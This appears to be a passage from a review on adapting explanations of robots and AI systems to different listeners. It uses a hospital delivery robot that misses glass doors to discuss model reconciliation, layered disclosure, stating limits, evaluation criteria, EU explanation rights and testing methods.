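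Other researchers have proposed simpler ways to choose a level of detail. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) reports little research on robots that adjust explanations to the user, and suggests different levels for bystanders, operators and programmers. This is easy to build, but it would group the night porter with the bystanders, despite what he knows about the glass. *HEXAR* (2026) describes a robot architecture with separate explanation programs for activities such as navigation and for higher-level functions such as planning. A selector chooses which program should answer, based on the question. The robot doesn't have to guess who is asking, but the nurse and the engineer would ask the same question about the detour and so get the same explanation.

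### When the robot doesn't know who is asking

The worked example assumed that the robot had an accurate list of what the nurse and the engineer knew, but it might not know which of them it was talking to. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati give the robot a set of possible listeners instead of one. If the robot is unsure whether the listener knows each of four facts, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible listeners.

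They measure how robust an explanation is by adding up the probabilities of all the listeners it would work for:

R(E) = sum of P(H) over every possible listener H for whom C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Suppose 30% of people who meet the robot know that its laser misses glass, and 20% know what the cameras are for. Nobody knows that the cameras are off. "My laser misses glass" has a robustness of 80%, because it works for everyone except those who know what the cameras are for. "The lobby cameras are off" has a robustness of 30%, because it works only for people who already know that the laser misses glass. Together, the two sentences work for everybody.

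Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation that works for every possible listener "conformant". The same calculation also works for several people listening at once, so the robot could use these two sentences if the nurse and the engineer were in the corridor together. But some people will hear things they already know. The researchers suggest this may annoy them and reduce their trust, but they didn't test it.

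The robot can instead ask a question first. If the nurse says she doesn't know about the lobby cameras, it only needs to tell her about the glass. But that explanation fails as soon as she hears about the cameras. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that taking advantage of what people don't know might count as lying by omission.

Questions also take the listener's time, and they may not shorten the explanation. In four of the five parcel-delivery problems the researchers tried, their program asked two or three questions and then gave an explanation exactly as long as the one that needed no questions. If two sentences can explain a detour, the robot should probably just say both without asking questions first.

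### Learning from feedback

A system can try different explanations and see how each person responds, instead of modelling what people know. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with a simulated self-driving car. The car explained itself in sentences, with maps of the features that had influenced it, or with decision trees.

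These formats differed in how much people liked them and how well people performed with them, and a person's favourite was not always the most useful. The researchers therefore designed a method that considers both preference and performance, and it significantly improved performance.

This is a reason not to personalise explanations by ratings alone. A robot that learned from the ratings of nurses who hadn't yet seen a collision might keep repeating the slogan. The hospital would do better to record whether people hold the glass doors open after hearing an explanation.

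The driving studies personalised the format of an explanation, which is a different problem from choosing its facts. Even if the engineer prefers decision trees, one that leaves out the cameras won't help her.

### Asking a language model to write for an audience

Language models may make most of this unnecessary. The hospital could give a model the robot's technical manual and ask for one version for nurses and another for engineers. This would work only if the model finds the right level for each group and keeps the content sound when it simplifies the wording.

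*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models fit their answers to "why" questions to readers at elementary school, high school and graduate school. People judging as a teacher might thought GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level 50% of the time, compared with 79% for explanations put together by laypeople. In a second study, people judged explanations by their own needs and found GPT-4's about 20% less suitable on average than the laypeople's. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so the hospital would need to repeat the test with the model it planned to use.

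Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked at soundness in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. Three of them, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the language models' summaries as in summaries by human writers.

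A typical overgeneralisation turns "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". The hospital's slogan makes the same mistake.

The study looked at summaries of research rather than explanations of robots, and a broad conclusion can still be true. The models it tested are also out of date. But the newer ones tended to generalise more than the older ones, so it would be unwise to assume, without checking, that later models have fixed the problem.

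It would be safer to choose the facts before choosing the words. The hospital could use model reconciliation, or ask an engineer, to decide which facts the nurse must hear, in this case those about the glass and the cameras. A language model could then phrase those two facts for her, and a person could check that it had kept both. Nobody seems to have compared this method with simply asking a language model for a version that nurses will understand.

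### When the system misjudges its listener

A robot that misidentifies its listener's role will give the wrong explanation, telling the engineer about the glass or the nurse about the cameras.

| What the robot says | Nurse | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| "My laser misses glass" | The detour makes sense until she hears about the cameras | She learns nothing, and the detour still looks wrong |
| "The lobby cameras are off" | The detour still looks wrong | The detour makes sense |
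| Both | The detour makes sense | The detour makes sense, and she hears one thing she knew |

Kass and Finin thought that a knowledgeable user given an explanation written for a novice would probably still understand it, but might find it too long and skip parts. The engineer's case is worse, because the novice's explanation leaves out the one fact she needs. She may conclude that the robot's software ignores the cameras and waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

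The nurse's confusion is easier to notice because she will probably ask, "What cameras?" Laypeople in Wittwer and colleagues' experiment also asked questions when experts overestimated their knowledge.

A user model can also go out of date. TAILOR updated its record of what the user knew after each description. That is reasonable within one conversation, but people forget things over several months.

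The robot's most serious mistakes may be about the lobby rather than the listener. Model reconciliation always moves the listener's beliefs towards the robot's model, so it only helps if that model is right. Suppose the engineer has just switched the cameras back on, but the robot's software hasn't registered the change. The robot will tell her they are off, and its explanation will pass every test in the formula. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a listener who disputes a correction and gets the robot's model changed instead, but their algorithm doesn't include that exchange.

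The robot can at least watch for signs that an explanation has failed. Paris suggests that someone who asks the same question twice probably didn't understand the answer, perhaps because it assumed too much. If the engineer asks again about the detour, it's more likely that the answer told her nothing new. Either way, the robot should say something different the second time.

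## Adding detail, limits and practice without overload

The hospital could tell the nurse a lot about glass doors, but she may remember only a sentence of it, because her training session also covers loading, charging and what to do in a fire. Giving her everything in writing could backfire too. In Kizilcec's study, disappointed learners trusted their grades less after a full breakdown than after a moderate explanation.

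To get more across, researchers have tried releasing detail in steps, stating a system's limits outright, showing people its failures, and pairing explanations so that one corrects what people wrongly read into the other.

### Detail in steps

Progressive disclosure means giving a short explanation first, then more detail in steps or on request, as with a "read more" link. It seems like an obvious way to offer a full explanation without overloading anyone.

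In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested explanations of the data an AI system had learned from, including how it was collected and what it contained. They wrote a summary and a detailed version with the same core content, and presented each either all at once or in steps. The 32 participants used the explanations to assess AI systems, then answered questionnaires and gave interviews.

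The detailed version took more mental effort, but people preferred it. They also trusted the system more, considered it fairer and felt they understood it better. Presenting the information in steps made people feel they had learned more, but it did not effectively reduce the effort.

This may be partly because there was little overload to relieve. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt put the average load for detailed explanations at only 3.5 on a seven-point scale. A study of 32 people could also easily miss a small benefit.

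A project page on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports that people who got the details in steps wrote the best critiques of the AI system, with a mental load close to that of people who read summaries. It also reports that users felt more comfortable with summaries. The paper's abstract contradicts the page on both mental load and preference. The abstract is the safer source, so designers shouldn't count on steps to make a long explanation as easy to take in as a summary.

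It is also unclear whether the detailed version gave people a better understanding. The companion paper describes the critiques as a limited test of understanding, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also overlooked some parts of the detailed explanations. Anik and Bunt worry that people may overestimate how much they know, while an evaluation based on trust and perceived understanding would count the explanation as a success.

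Selective reading is a serious problem for the hospital because progressive disclosure depends on people choosing to read on. In Kim and colleagues' study, most participants never opened any of the sources that came with a chatbot's answers. If the hospital puts the fact about glass doors behind a link called "More about obstacles", many nurses will read only the first layer, which just repeats the old slogan. Every layer has to be safe for someone who reads no further, so the first should include the exception for glass. The reason for the exception can go in a later layer.

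### Stating limits

Stating a limit takes the least effort of these methods. Ventura and colleagues tested it in their skin-lesion study by varying how they introduced the AI. One group saw no examples of the AI's readings, and the other four saw two each. One of those four also learned about a limitation: slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's reading of the same lesion.

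Everyone then rated 15 readings. Each came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the reading was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it.

| Introduction | Average trust in the readings (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident readings | 70 |
| Two unconfident readings | 71 |
| One confident and one unconfident reading | 71 |
| One of each, plus the limitation | 73 |

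People who knew about the limitation trusted the readings about 6 points more than people who saw no examples, the only statistically significant difference involving either group. But they had also seen two examples, so it is fairer to compare them with people who saw one reading of each kind without hearing about the limitation. The difference between those groups was only 2 points, which could easily be chance. The study therefore suggests that a hospital can admit a limitation without losing much trust, but it doesn't show that admitting one raises trust.

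Stating a limit is meant to bring trust closer to what the machine deserves, but the evidence that it does so is weak. The researchers compared people's trust with six measures of the AI's performance. Only three measures showed a significant difference between the limitation group and the group without examples in how far trust was from performance.

One reason may be that participants couldn't do much with the warning. Someone who knows that a rotated photograph might get a different score still can't tell which of 15 readings is wrong. A warning like "It often misses glass doors" is more useful because a nurse can see when she is at a glass door and knows what to do.

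Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the introduction. The study used five sets of 15 cases, and the AI made different mistakes in each. On average, the set people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's performance, while the introduction explained another 3%.

This comparison exaggerates the importance of the cases, because some of the performance measures differed from set to set. Suppose everyone rated their trust at 70, whatever they saw. Someone whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, and someone whose AI was right 90% of the time would be off by 20 points. The cases would explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had learned anything from them. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction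 another 5.4%, so both had similarly small effects.

The researchers also found no sign that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, although the statistical models they built to test this did not give reliable results. Participants never found out which readings were right, so they had little to learn from.

### Watching the machine fail

A model hospital can also show people the failure. *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems* (Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues, 2023) used a tabletop one with rooms, doors, windows and a 3D-printed robot. A tablet held over the model first displayed simulated laser beams as red lines coming from the robot, then only a bar graph of the distances they measured.

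In one exercise, the robot stood in two different hallways that produced the same graph, so participants could see why a robot might confuse the two. In another, which took less than two minutes, it moved towards things that a laser can miss, including a glass door and a table with thin legs.

A separate session covered object detection software, which finds and labels things in a camera image. Participants tried to make the software miss a wet floor sign by moving the camera, changing the light or putting other objects in the way.

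Participants answered "Predict-Reason-Fix" questions before and after each session. They looked at pictures of several situations, predicted which would make the technology fail, and then chose the reason and the best remedy. A nurse taking a test like this would have to pick the picture of the glass door, recognize that the laser goes through the glass, and choose holding the door open as the remedy.

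For navigation, the session improved people's ability to reason about failures, and it worked better in person than as a website with videos. For object detection, people already did well before the session, so they had less to gain. Scores fell among those who used the website, possibly because they were bored or tired. *Crafting Quality Law and Policy for Robotics*, a summary of the wider project by Grimm, Smart and colleagues, attributes people's understanding of object detection to everyday apps that use computer vision. The hospital could probably spend less time explaining a camera than a laser.

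Balali and colleagues suggest that physically causing failures works better than watching them. Their navigation results can't really establish this, because the experimenter moved the robot after participants had found it awkward to do so while holding the tablet. The researchers also acknowledge that people in the room with an experimenter may have paid closer attention.

The hospital would most like to copy the glass door, but that part has the least evidence behind it. The navigation questions before and after the session covered things like whether the robot could work out where it was. The obstacle exercise had only one question of its own, which people answered during the session. The study also tested people straight away, so it doesn't show what they would remember a month later, and it tested reasoning rather than trust.

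When people could look at pictures of specific situations, they did better than the researchers had expected, even before the navigation session. Balali and colleagues think such pictures may work better than a general question such as "when do you think a robot might get lost?" The trainer could easily show staff a photograph of the robot facing a closed glass door and ask what will happen next.

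A live demonstration is riskier than it sounds, because the hospital's robot stops at 75% of glass doors. If the trainer sends it towards one, it will probably stop, and the nurse will learn the opposite of the lesson. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is:

1 − 0.75ⁿ

The chance is 25% with one attempt, 76% with five and about 90% with eight. Balali and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the laser. The hospital could instead show a video of a real collision, as long as the trainer also mentions that the robot usually stops.

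### Pairing explanations

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* proposes identifying the wrong conclusions people are likely to draw from an explanation, then adding a second explanation that corrects them.

The paper gives the example of a program that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. One explanation shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the patient may conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough. A second explanation gives the smallest change that would improve the prediction, such as slightly lower blood pressure combined with more exercise. By itself, the second explanation could make him think blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the first corrects that impression.

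A good second explanation adds something new, perhaps at a different level of detail, without repeating much. It also needs enough in common with the first for people to connect them. The paper expresses part of this as a formula:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, and IG is the amount it adds. The gain is greatest when the explanations don't overlap, but people may then fail to see how the two fit together, so the paper recommends a small overlap.

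The formula is less exact than it looks, because the paper suggests rough ways to estimate H, such as an explanation's length or the number of features it mentions, but no single way to calculate it. The formula also counts any new information, relevant or not. Adding "the battery lasts nine hours" to "it stops for people, beds and trolleys" would count as a large gain, even though it wouldn't help anyone at a glass door.

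That paper did not test the idea on people, but *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) did, and found that putting explanations side by side isn't enough. The researchers interviewed nine people about a program that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time, and answered questions about it. Some questions couldn't be answered from the explanation shown, but people rarely noticed and usually answered anyway. For example, one explanation used curves to show how the score would change if the applicant's details changed. One participant assumed that the steepest curve showed which factor "affected the current result the most", but the curves couldn't establish that.

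The nine participants then saw all three explanations, which together answered every question. Many stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive, treating the others as confirmation if those seemed to agree with it and ignoring them if not. Participants also often kept their mistaken ideas after using a chatbot that only found the right explanation for each question.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells people when and why the explanation in front of them can't answer their question, then gives them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. One group saw an explanation with a brief note on what it meant. A second group also used a version of the chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and another used the full version.

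Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people got right.

| Explanation | With a brief note | Limits pointed out | Limits pointed out, plus a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of what raised or lowered the score | 29% | 50% | 66% |
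| Curves of how the score would change | 16% | 34% | 61% |

People who used the full chatbot also did about 13 points better on the questions that the explanation *could* answer. So they seem to have learned to tell these questions from the ones it couldn't answer, rather than just to answer "cannot tell" more often.

However, the people who used either chatbot had more practice. They had to ask it at least ten questions, and they spent about six minutes longer on the whole study than the group without a chatbot. No online group got a second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first, so the evidence that a second explanation alone would fail comes only from the nine interviews. The study did not measure trust in the program or whether people made better decisions.

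Pointing out limits also had a small drawback. People whose chatbot only pointed out limits rated the chart as less detailed than people who had just the brief note, although both groups saw the same chart. Adding a second explanation removed the difference.

Xuan and colleagues based their design partly on research into how people give up mistaken beliefs. Because the right answer alone often isn't enough, it works better to name the mistake, explain why it is wrong and offer something to replace it. The trainer could do this in two sentences: "You've seen it stop at wooden doors, so you might expect it to stop at glass ones. It often doesn't, because its laser goes through glass, so hold those doors open."

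### Cost and audience

None of these studies compares the four methods with each other, so choosing between them is a matter of judgment.

| Method | Listener's time | Work for the hospital | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a limit | Seconds | Finding out about the limit | Everyone who meets the robot, including visitors |
| Detail in steps | As long as they choose to read | Writing several layers and keeping them up to date | Groups who need different amounts of detail |
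| Watching failures | Two minutes for one exercise, or about 40 for a full session with tests | A model or video, and someone to run the session | Staff who work with the robot every day |
| Paired explanations | Seconds for a sentence, or several minutes with a chatbot | Finding out what people wrongly assume | People likely to make a particular mistake |

A visitor will never attend a training session, so the hospital has to rely on a sentence he can read as the robot approaches. Nurses will meet the robot for years, so a few minutes of practice is worthwhile for them. A technician would probably find the practice tedious, but if the material is divided into steps, she can skip what she knows and go straight to the figures.

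Pairing may be especially useful for people who know a lot about a different machine. The robotics student already knows that sensors have limits, so a general warning might not help him. He needs a direct comparison with the ultrasound robot he used before.

The hospital can't state every limit. The robot can't climb stairs, for example, and its laser might miss a thin table leg as well as a glass door. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* argues that long lists of limitations are impractical and risk overwhelming people. A limit is worth stating if people would guess wrong about it and could do something useful once they knew. The hospital can leave out the stairs, because nobody expects a wheeled robot to climb them.

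### A layered account of the hospital robot

The hospital could combine these methods like this:

- On the robot, for everyone: "Stops for people, beds and trolleys. Often misses glass doors, so please hold them open."
- On a card for staff: "It finds obstacles with a laser, and most of the light goes straight through glass. You will see it stop at glass doors, sometimes several times in a row. Don't count on it."
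- In the training session: the trainer shows photographs of the robot approaching a bed, a wooden door and a glass door. Staff say where it might fail, why, and what they would do. They then watch a video of it hitting the glass.
- In the technicians' notes: "In 1,000 recorded encounters, it stopped at 15 of 20 closed glass doors and 975 of 980 other obstacles. Repeat the glass door test after any change to the scanner."

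The label on the robot pairs a reassuring statement with the exception people are least likely to guess. Someone who reads nothing else will still know what to do. The card explains the exception, which could help a nurse work out that a glass partition might be a problem too.

The layers only work if they agree. If a replacement scanner makes the robot stop at every glass door, the hospital should update the label and the card as well as the technicians' notes. Otherwise staff will keep holding doors open for no reason, and once they notice that the label is wrong, they may take the next warning less seriously.

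## Criteria for an appropriate explanation, and how to test them

The hospital now has a label, a card, a training session and some technical notes, and its manager wants to know whether they are good explanations. Robot designers, social scientists, a standards body and a court have set out criteria for explanations. Their lists overlap, but each addresses a different problem, and an explanation can do well on one list and badly on another.

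### What a robot should be able to account for

Langley and colleagues think that explainable agency requires four abilities:

- **Explaining its planning.** The robot can list the options it considered, what it expected from each, and why it chose one of them.
- **Reporting its actions.** It can describe what it did in more or less detail, and relate this to its goals and plans.
- **Explaining departures from the plan.** It can describe what went differently and how it adapted. If asked, it can also suggest what might have worked better.
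- **Using familiar concepts.** It talks about beliefs, goals and activities, whatever format its software uses.

Suppose the delivery robot sets off for the pharmacy by the east corridor, finds a bed in the way, turns back and hits a glass door in the west corridor. It should be able to explain that it first chose the east corridor because that route was shorter, and switched to the west one because of the bed. It should also use the word "bed" instead of giving the coordinates of an obstacle.

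The robot has to record its options and reasons as it goes, because a robot that keeps only its final route can't report what else it considered. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, adds that the reasons must be the real ones rather than a plausible story put together afterwards. This requirement rules out agents that act on opaque policies learned from large amounts of data. He also wants the answer to contain only the detail needed to convey the reasons for the decision in question.

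Langley and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could have all four abilities and still explain itself badly. To judge the quality of its explanations, they suggest asking people to rate the answers, measuring people's trust, and testing whether people can predict what the robot will do.

### What people ask for

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed over 250 publications from the social sciences and drew four conclusions about everyday explanations:

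- They are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil.
- They are selective. People expect one or two causes, not all of them.
- They are social. What the explainer mentions depends on what the explainer thinks the listener believes.
- They rely on causes more than probabilities. A statistic is unsatisfying without a cause behind it.

In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and someone asks why it didn't choose "beetle". A sufficient answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The person doesn't need to hear that their eyes and wings also differ. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that contrastive questions like this one are often easier to answer, because the explainer only has to know the difference between the two cases.

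*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* shows how much shorter an explanation can be when it only has to say why an agent did one thing rather than another. In one example, a software agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that Ann is out of her office, where there is better coffee, and that the agent prefers the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two parts remain: it had its own and prefers to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, contrastive explanations stayed about the same length as the full ones grew beyond ten parts.

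A contrastive explanation only works if the explainer picks the right foil, meaning the alternative the listener has in mind. In one scenario, the explanation covered why a robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. People preferred the full version, possibly because tossing the pancake had never occurred to them. The question "Why did the robot hit the door?" also has more than one possible foil. A nurse may be asking why the robot didn't stop, which the laser explains, or why it didn't go the usual way, which the bed explains.

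Miller's criteria describe how people explain things to each other, and he points out that people choose causes in biased ways. Meeting the criteria therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The trainer's slogan, for example, meets them by being selective and suiting a conversation very well, but it could still be a poor explanation.

### Twelve properties and four principles

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) combines criteria from earlier XAI research into twelve properties called the Co-12. One of these, *correctness*, means soundness.

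| Concerns | Property | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true of the model |
| Content | Completeness | It covers enough of what the model does |
| Content | Consistency | Identical cases get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | It answers "why not?" or "what if?" |
| Content | Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand |
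| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and structure are clear |
| Presentation | Confidence | It indicates how certain the model or the explanation is |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | It fits what the user already knows and believes |
| User | Controllability | The user can question or correct it |

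Researchers still use the list. *EXCODER* (2026), for example, relies on it to evaluate explanations of data that change over time.

People easily confuse coherence with correctness. If a model has learned nonsense, a correct explanation of it will look like nonsense, and a user may blame the explanation. An incorrect explanation can also look sensible. Nauta and colleagues cite research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model. Some of these maps closely resembled the output of a program that only traces edges, so people could easily have mistaken the highlighted outlines for what had influenced the model.

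Nauta and colleagues also looked at how researchers had tested 312 new XAI methods presented at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked reasonable. Only 22% tested explanations on people, and about a quarter of those (roughly 5% of all the papers) used experts in the relevant field. The 73 papers that measured only one of the twelve properties often chose coherence. Anjomshoae and colleagues found similar gaps in research on robots, where a considerable share of the 62 papers they reviewed were purely conceptual, had no evaluation or dealt with fairly simple scenarios.

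The US standards institute, NIST, has a shorter list. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should:

1. give evidence or reasons for what it does (*explanation*);
2. make them understandable to the people they are for (*meaningful*);
3. correctly reflect how it reached its output (*explanation accuracy*);
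4. operate only in conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough (*knowledge limits*).

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so even the meal app's empty explanations would satisfy it. The fourth principle could do the most to prevent unpleasant surprises. If someone shows a bird-identification program a picture of an apple, it should report that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should report that instead of guessing.

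Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on testing whether systems recognise their limits. Recognising them can be difficult because a confidence threshold only helps when the system's confidence is low. When a robot's laser passes straight through a glass door, the corridor looks empty and nothing lowers the robot's confidence. People therefore have to point out the limit, either by marking the door on the robot's map or by putting a label on the robot.

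### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

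This explanation was short and easy to follow, but it gave CK no idea why the phone company had turned her down. An expert appointed by a Vienna court went to the other extreme. He thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check the result.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and handing over an algorithm isn't enough. Under the full judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, a detailed description of every step isn't enough either, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If it believes an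 explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court also said that people can't properly exercise their right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. It suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

A company could abuse that suggestion, like the bank in the earlier example that advised a woman to pay off some debt without mentioning that her gender had counted against her. But the judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used, so leaving out her gender should not be acceptable.

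Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies by Agent Liability EU, says this right covers anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system. The organisation that used the system to make the decision has to give the explanation, not the one that built it.

It is less clear when this right takes effect. The EU adopted changes to the Act in June 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reports in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit, now apply from 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. But *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a guide to the original proposal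 by the law firm Kennedys, describes the delay as applying to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Organisations would be unwise to assume they can ignore this right until the end of 2027. In any case, people like CK already have their rights under the GDPR.

Neither law is likely to help a nurse who wants to know why a robot took a detour, because the rights they grant concern decisions that significantly affect a person. The hospital can still use part of the Court's reasoning, but it should also ask what the listener needs to do with the explanation.

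### When the criteria conflict

A short explanation leaves things out and may not be accurate. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding in technical detail to a colleague, more simply to a student, and differently again to her parents. An extreme example of a short explanation is the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out why forecasters expect a tornado, but which people can understand immediately and act on by running for shelter. A little more information may still help when people have stopped listening after too many false alarms.

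Purpose can settle many of these conflicts. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that understanding a system is valuable only if it helps people achieve their goals, and they distinguish three groups by what those goals are:

| Group | What they need to understand | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by the system | What would have made it act differently | A visitor in the robot's path |
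| Users | What it is for, and when it does and doesn't work | A nurse |
| Engineers | How it works inside | The engineer who maintains it |

People can change groups. While a nurse is investigating why the robot keeps failing, she has an engineer's goal and needs an engineer's explanation.

Zhou and Danks even accept false explanations if the falsehoods only matter in situations the person will never be in. They also think an account of what would have changed the result needn't match how the system works internally. The Court of Justice is stricter, because it requires an explanation of what the company actually did. The two positions fit different purposes. If CK only wanted a phone contract, it might be enough to know what would get her one, but to challenge the refusal she needs to know the procedure the company actually used.

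Nauta and colleagues ask that explanations be consistent and that they suit the user. These criteria are compatible as long as the listener counts as part of the case. The nurse and the engineer should get different explanations of the same detour, but two nurses who know the same things and ask the same question should get the same one.

Whether to give causes or probabilities also depends on what the explanation is for. A nurse at a glass door needs only the cause, but someone deciding whether to replace the scanner also needs probabilities.

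However, whether an explanation is good depends on whose purpose it is meant to serve. If the hospital wants staff to accept the robot quickly, the slogan may be an excellent explanation, but it is a bad one for a nurse who wants to get the medicines to the ward.

### Why ratings can reward over-simplification

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people what they think of it. Phillips and colleagues mention a scale by Hoffman and colleagues for measuring satisfaction with explanations, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* used questions by Hoffman's group about explanation quality and trust. Ratings can show, for example, that people find an explanation too tedious to read, in which case they won't learn much from it.

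But people can only rate what they notice. A nurse who hears "it stops for anything in its way" can't tell that something is missing, so she may well rate it as clear, complete and satisfying. The version that includes the exception takes longer and sounds less reassuring. If she gives her ratings at the end of training, she hasn't yet seen a case where the exception applies. Some critics cited by Nauta and colleagues believe that user studies are strongly biased towards simple explanations that match what people already expect, even if other explanations reflect the model better.

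Zhou and Danks add that self-reports measure whether people find a system intelligible, not whether they understand what they need to. In Nimmo and colleagues' study, how intelligible people found a system was almost unrelated to whether they understood what they needed to.

People don't always rate the simplest explanation highest. The music listeners who saw one-feature explanations trusted them least, because the reasons given repeatedly made no sense to the listeners. An over-simplified explanation is most likely to get good ratings when it is plausible.

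Preference and trust ratings can also disagree. The 104 participants in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the other two. Yet the contrastive explanations led to more trust in both systems. The paper treats this as a good result because the systems were trustworthy, but the ratings alone would have looked just as good if the systems had been making mistakes.

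In two scenarios, people who got the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation. (Their trust was also lower, but not significantly.) That doubt was unhelpful in this experiment, but it would have been valuable if the system had been wrong. To judge whether doubt is helpful, researchers need to know whether the system deserved to be trusted.

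The hospital could learn more by collecting the ratings again after staff have seen a collision. If the slogan's score drops sharply and the other version's doesn't, the first ratings measured the wrong thing.

### Asking people to predict

A prediction test has right answers. Phillips and colleagues describe two kinds of test. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and predict what the system will do. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see what it did and predict what it would do if something changed. Some researchers have asked people what price a model would predict for a house and also what they thought the house was worth. Asking both questions separates knowing what the model will do from agreeing with it.

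The hospital could easily design a prediction test that the slogan passes. Only 20 of the robot's 1,000 recorded obstacles were closed glass doors, so if the trainer picks ten obstacles at random, the chance that none of them is a glass door is:

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

Four out of five such tests would therefore miss the problem. The trainer has to deliberately include glass doors and any other cases where a wrong prediction would matter.

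A yes-or-no question about glass doors would be no better. The robot stops at 75% of them, so a nurse who believes the slogan would answer "yes, it will stop" and usually be right.

The trainer could instead ask how likely the robot is to stop. The Brier score, a standard way to mark such answers, gives each prediction a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the probability the person gave and o is 1 if the robot stopped and 0 if it didn't. The table shows the average penalty at glass doors for three members of staff.

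| What the person heard | Their estimate that it will stop | Average penalty | Holds the door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It stops for anything in its way" | 99% | 0.245 | No |
| "It often misses glass doors" | 50% | 0.250 | Yes |
| "It stops at about 75% of glass doors" | 75% | 0.188 | Yes |

The first two get almost the same score, although only one of them prevents collisions. The score penalizes expecting too much of the robot no more than expecting too little, but for the hospital a collision is much worse than holding a door unnecessarily. Prediction is a good test for someone who needs accurate estimates, such as an engineer, but for a nurse it is more important to test what she would do.

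### Spotting errors and relying appropriately

Another test is whether an explanation helps people notice when the system is wrong. The trainer could show staff several of the robot's reports, such as "I delivered the medicines to Ward 6", next to what happened, and ask which reports they would question. Some reports must be correct, or someone who questions everything would get full marks. The trainer should count missed errors and false alarms separately. In Palod and colleagues' study, a single rate made one-sided arguments look helpful even though people who read them accepted slightly more wrong answers.

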